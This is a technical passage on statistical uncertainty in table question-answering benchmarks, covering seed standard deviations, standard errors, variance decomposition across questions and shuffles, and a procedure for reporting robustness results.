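GPT-3.5's published seed standard deviation of 1.20 points seems to come from dividing the sum of squared deviations by five instead of four. If the test had 175 questions, as the accuracies imply, the net change in each shuffle is a whole number of questions. No set of five whole numbers with the right mean gives 1.20 after division by four, but several do after division by five. The same is true of the Emds of all six systems under row shuffling. Dividing by four raises GPT-3.5's standard deviation to 1.34 points.

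A reader might want any of three different measures of uncertainty:

| Measure | GPT-3.5, shuffled rows | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Seed standard deviation | 1.34 points | How far one shuffle of these tables typically falls from the average |
| Standard error over seeds | 0.60 points | How far the five-shuffle average typically falls from the average over all shuffles of these tables |
| Total standard error | About 2.2 points | How far the five-shuffle average typically falls from the average over all shuffles and all questions of this kind |

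The standard error over seeds is the seed standard deviation divided by √5. Running more seeds reduces the standard error. The standard deviation stays about the same, but its estimate becomes more precise. With 20 seeds, the standard error would be about 0.30 points.

*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the corresponding distinction for accuracy. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider range of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

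For GPT-3.5, the 95% interval for these 175 questions runs from −2.2 to +1.1 points. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five results give only a rough estimate of the spread. For similar questions in general, the interval runs from about −5.0 to +3.8. Both intervals are wider than the published ±1.20. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* criticises studies that use the spread between runs as their only measure of noise.

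### How well do five seeds measure the spread?

Five results are very few for estimating a standard deviation. If results from different seeds follow a bell curve, the true value has a 95% range of about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. For GPT-3.5, that is 0.8 to 3.9 points. Other numbers of seeds give these ranges:

| Seeds | True value divided by the estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
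| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 |

With five seeds per system, one published standard deviation has to be about 3.1 times another before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The standard deviations of 1.20 for GPT-3.5 and 0.98 for OmniTab therefore don't show that OmniTab is less affected by the choice of shuffle.

### How much do more seeds help?

More seeds reduce only part of the error in Emd. The variance of the questions' scores (−1 for a loss, +1 for a gain, 0 for no change) has two parts:

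- **Within questions (W):** how much the score on the same question varies from shuffle to shuffle.
- **Between questions (B):** how much the average score, over all possible shuffles, varies from question to question.

For a single shuffle, B + W equals VP − Emd². With K shuffles of N questions, only W shrinks:

Standard error of mean Emd = √((B + W / K) / N)

The published averages are enough for a rough estimate of both parts for GPT-3.5:

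1. The total, B + W, is 0.113, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points for one shuffle.
2. If questions vary independently, the squared seed standard deviation is W / N. So W is about 175 × 0.0134² = 0.031.
3. The rest, B, is 0.113 − 0.031 = 0.082.
4. With five shuffles, the standard error is √((0.082 + 0.031 / 5) / 175), or about 2.2 points.

Using the published 1.20 in the last step would give 2.3 points. In either case, using five shuffles instead of one barely reduces the error, and unlimited shuffles would still leave an error of about 2.2 points. Doubling the number of questions and shuffling each table once would lower the error to 1.8 points, with fewer than half as many runs on shuffled tables as five shuffles would need.

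Treating the five shuffles as 875 separate questions understates the error at 1.1 points, about half the right size, because it counts each question five times.

### How reliable is this estimate?

The estimate of W comes from only five numbers, so the seed standard deviation could be as low as 0.8 points. The most that independent changes allow is about 2.3 points, which would occur if GPT-3.5's initially correct answers were all equally likely to change, and likewise its initially wrong ones. As the standard deviation rises from 0.8 to 2.3 points, the error with five shuffles falls from 2.4 to 1.4 points, so extra seeds may help more than the central estimate suggests.

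The calculation also assumes that the changes on different questions are independent, which is plausible when each table gets its own random order. A question that starts out correct can only score 0 or −1, and one that starts out wrong can only score 0 or +1. Each question therefore adds the same amount to the variance of Emd as to the variance of VP. If questions change independently, the two metrics should have about the same standard deviation across seeds, which can be checked against the published figures.

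On WikiTableQuestions, GPT-3.5's standard deviations for EMD and VP are 1.20 and 1.42 points, which fits. On WikiSQL they are 0.13 and 1.11 points. If predictions changed independently across the roughly 5,500 questions, the standard deviation of VP would be at most about 0.4 points, so losses and gains must have risen and fallen together from run to run. LLaMA2 and Binder show the same pattern, but the trained table models do not. A change in the model service or its settings could affect a whole run, but Zhou and colleagues report nothing that would identify the cause. The formula is therefore unreliable for the VPs of these three systems on WikiSQL.

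Shared error may also come from GPT-3.5's answers on the unshuffled tables. Zhou and colleagues give a single accuracy for those tables, so they probably compared all five shuffles with one original run. If GPT-3.5 happened to get a question wrong in that run, the question may appear as a gain in all five comparisons. Repeating the original run averages out this noise, which adding more shuffles does not do.

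### Are questions or repeats the better investment?

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026; not the FREB-TQA team) measured how much repeated runs improve accuracy estimates. It tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. On average, a model's five runs on a problem all passed or all failed 79.7% of the time, which left little variation for repetition to remove. Even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

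The corresponding figure for GPT-3.5's Emd is about 15%, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. Differences in difficulty between questions add to B in an accuracy score but largely cancel in Emd, so repeated runs can matter more for Emd. The programming study also used a temperature of only 0.3.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds a much larger benefit from repetition when two models answer the same questions. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from varying answers. Whether to add seeds or questions thus depends on the system, temperature and metric, so a small pilot is a better guide than a fixed rule. Zhou, Wen and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs.

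Perturbations that are the same for every question need separate treatment. A row shuffle is different for each table, so even one seed averages over many orders. But if a researcher rewords the instructions, every question gets the same new wording. A wording that lowers accuracy on all of them causes an error that more questions cannot remove. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, includes this in a formula for planning tests. Without its terms for graders and temperature, it is:

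Variance of the average = questions / N + wordings / V + (question–wording combinations) / (N × V) + repeats / (N × V × R)

Each word in a numerator stands for the variance from that source. N is the number of questions, V the number of wordings and R the number of repeats. The second term does not contain N, so only more wordings can reduce it. The ten meaningless texts that Zhang and colleagues placed in front of every question also count as wordings.

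In Messing's test on MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the three terms involving wording for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. The best plan was to add questions until all 200 were in use, then add wordings. At larger budgets, this roughly halved the error compared with asking each question once in a single wording. The worst plan was to ask the same questions three times in one wording, which gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the best plan. These results are for accuracy, and wording could account for a larger share of the variance in Emd.

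### How many questions ever change?

A mean VP doesn't show whether the same questions change in every shuffle. With GPT-3.5's VP of 11.31%, very different shares of the questions could have changed at least once in five shuffles. The last column below also uses the 52 losses and 47 gains inferred from the published averages:

| Pattern of changes | From VP alone | With losses and gains |
|---|---|---|
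| The same questions every time | 11% | 12% |
| Independent changes, with equal chances | 45% | 42% |
| As few repeats as possible | 57% | 52% |

In the middle row, the last column allows different chances for initially correct and initially wrong answers. The figure in the bottom row falls from 57% to 52% because GPT-3.5 started with only 39 wrong answers, so some of the 47 gains must involve the same question.

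The low standard deviation across seeds is weak evidence that the same questions changed repeatedly. If the changes were independent, we would expect a standard deviation of about 2.3 points instead of 1.34, but five shuffles would produce a value this low by chance about one time in seven.

A researcher with the individual results can settle this by calculating each question's flip frequency, the share of seeds on which its correctness differs from the original run. The average flip frequency is the mean VP. The individual values also provide a better estimate of the within-question variance:

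W = average over questions of f × (1 − f) × K / (K − 1)

Here f is a question's flip frequency and K is the number of seeds. This uses every question's results instead of the five averages, and it doesn't require the questions to change independently.

If the answer to a question changes in all five shuffles, the system may answer differently whenever the order is not the original, or the original answer may have been a fluke. Repeating the original run, as for the noise floor, helps to tell these cases apart.

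### Worst case and best case

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends three kinds of accuracy for questions with several wordings: the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording, its average accuracy, and the share it gets right in at least one wording. The same measures work for shuffles. For GPT-3.5 on the original tables and five row shuffles, the published averages give:

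| Measure | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Correct in all six versions | 48.0% to 71.4% |
| Average accuracy | 77.2% |
| Correct in at least one version | 83.4% to 100% |

Average accuracy is the relevant measure for someone who will see each table in one arbitrary order. The first measure matters more if a wrong answer in any order is unacceptable, or if someone could keep reordering a table until the system makes a mistake. The averages are consistent with values of the first measure that span more than 23 points, and only the individual results can narrow that range.

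In *The Mighty ToRR*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that measures the gap between a model's highest and lowest scores across versions of the same question. They gave 14 models questions from ten table datasets, usually 100 from each. Each table appeared in seven text formats, such as HTML and JSON, and each format had five structures (original, swapped rows, swapped columns, transposed, and empty rows added), for a total of 35 versions. The robustness score is 1 minus the average gap across questions.

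If answers are scored only as right or wrong, a question's range is 1 when its results are mixed and 0 otherwise, so the average range is the share of questions with mixed results. Some of the ten datasets use partial credit, so the overall averages can't be read as that share. They ran from 0.49 for Mixtral 8x7B to 0.70 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models. No text format was best overall, and the structural changes did not consistently raise or lower performance. As with Emd and VP, the average effect was small even though results on individual questions varied widely.

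Range and worst-case scores depend on the number of versions. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly, independently for each version. The chance that it answers some versions correctly and others incorrectly is 23% with five versions and 83% with 35. Ranges and worst cases from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies used the same number and kinds of versions. A single grading error can also change a question's range from 0 to 1.

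### How many seeds or versions are enough?

The number of versions needed depends on what the researcher wants to know. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues studied how many it takes to rank models consistently. They repeatedly drew random sets of versions, ranked the models on each set, and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. Going from one version to ten raised W by more than 0.35 on average, with the largest gains between about two and eight versions. Part of this increase is automatic, because larger sets drawn from the same 35 versions overlap more.

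They also found that 50 questions in two versions each gave rankings about as reliable as 100 questions in one version. Using two versions means fewer questions to write and label, but the model still has to produce 100 answers.

Classifying individual questions requires more runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B 20 times on each prompt and recorded whether it refused. A single run matched the majority of the 20 for 92.5% of the prompts, and the majority of three runs matched it for 95%. These figures are slightly inflated because the smaller samples came from the same 20 runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) recommends between 4 and 16 answers per question.

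Detecting rare changes takes even more shuffles. If a model's prediction for a question changes on 10% of shuffles, five shuffles will miss the change 59% of the time and 20 will miss it 12% of the time. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models kept giving new answers as the number of paraphrases rose to five, so the worst result over five versions is unlikely to be the true worst case.

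None of these studies measures how many row shuffles Emd and VP need. Five shuffles are a reasonable start for the averages, especially if extra questions are expensive. Twenty would be better for flip frequencies.

### A reporting procedure

1. **Choose the seeds before seeing any results.** In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), which compared 16 decoding seeds, some small models matched or beat larger ones with particular seeds. The scores varied most on small test sets. Anyone who picks a seed afterwards can therefore influence the ranking.
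2. **Save the perturbed files and give the same ones to every system.** Differences between systems then cannot come from easier or harder shuffles. Saving the files is safer than saving only the seeds, because another version of the software may turn the same seed into a different order.
3. **Repeat the original run, and run at least some of the perturbed files twice.** These repeats give the two noise floors.
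4. **Report the losses and gains for each seed.** Then give the mean Emd, the mean VP and their seed standard deviations, and name the number of seeds and the divisor. If the researchers also retrained the model, they should report that spread separately.
5. **Calculate the confidence interval by resampling questions.** Use the bootstrap, keep all the seeds' results for a question together, and take the middle 95% of the resampled mean Emds and VPs. If several questions share a table, resample whole tables.
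6. **Compare systems on the same resampled questions.** Subtract one system's mean Emd from the other's in each round, and take the middle 95% of these differences.
7. **Show how many questions changed on none, some or all of the seeds.** Give any worst-case score together with the number of seeds behind it.

Resampling questions does not capture effects shared by a whole run or by every question with the same wording. If VP varies between seeds as much as it did for GPT-3.5 on WikiSQL, or if the perturbation is a shared prompt, the interval must also account for variation between seeds or prompts. Estimating that variation requires more than a handful of seeds or prompts.

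The researcher should also release the result for every question on every run, as *Stochastic CHAOS* recommends for repeated answers. For GPT-3.5 on WikiTableQuestions, the file would have 175 rows, with one column for the original run and five for the shuffles. Readers could then count the questions whose result changed in at least one shuffle. From the published averages, they can only work out that this number is between 21 and 91.
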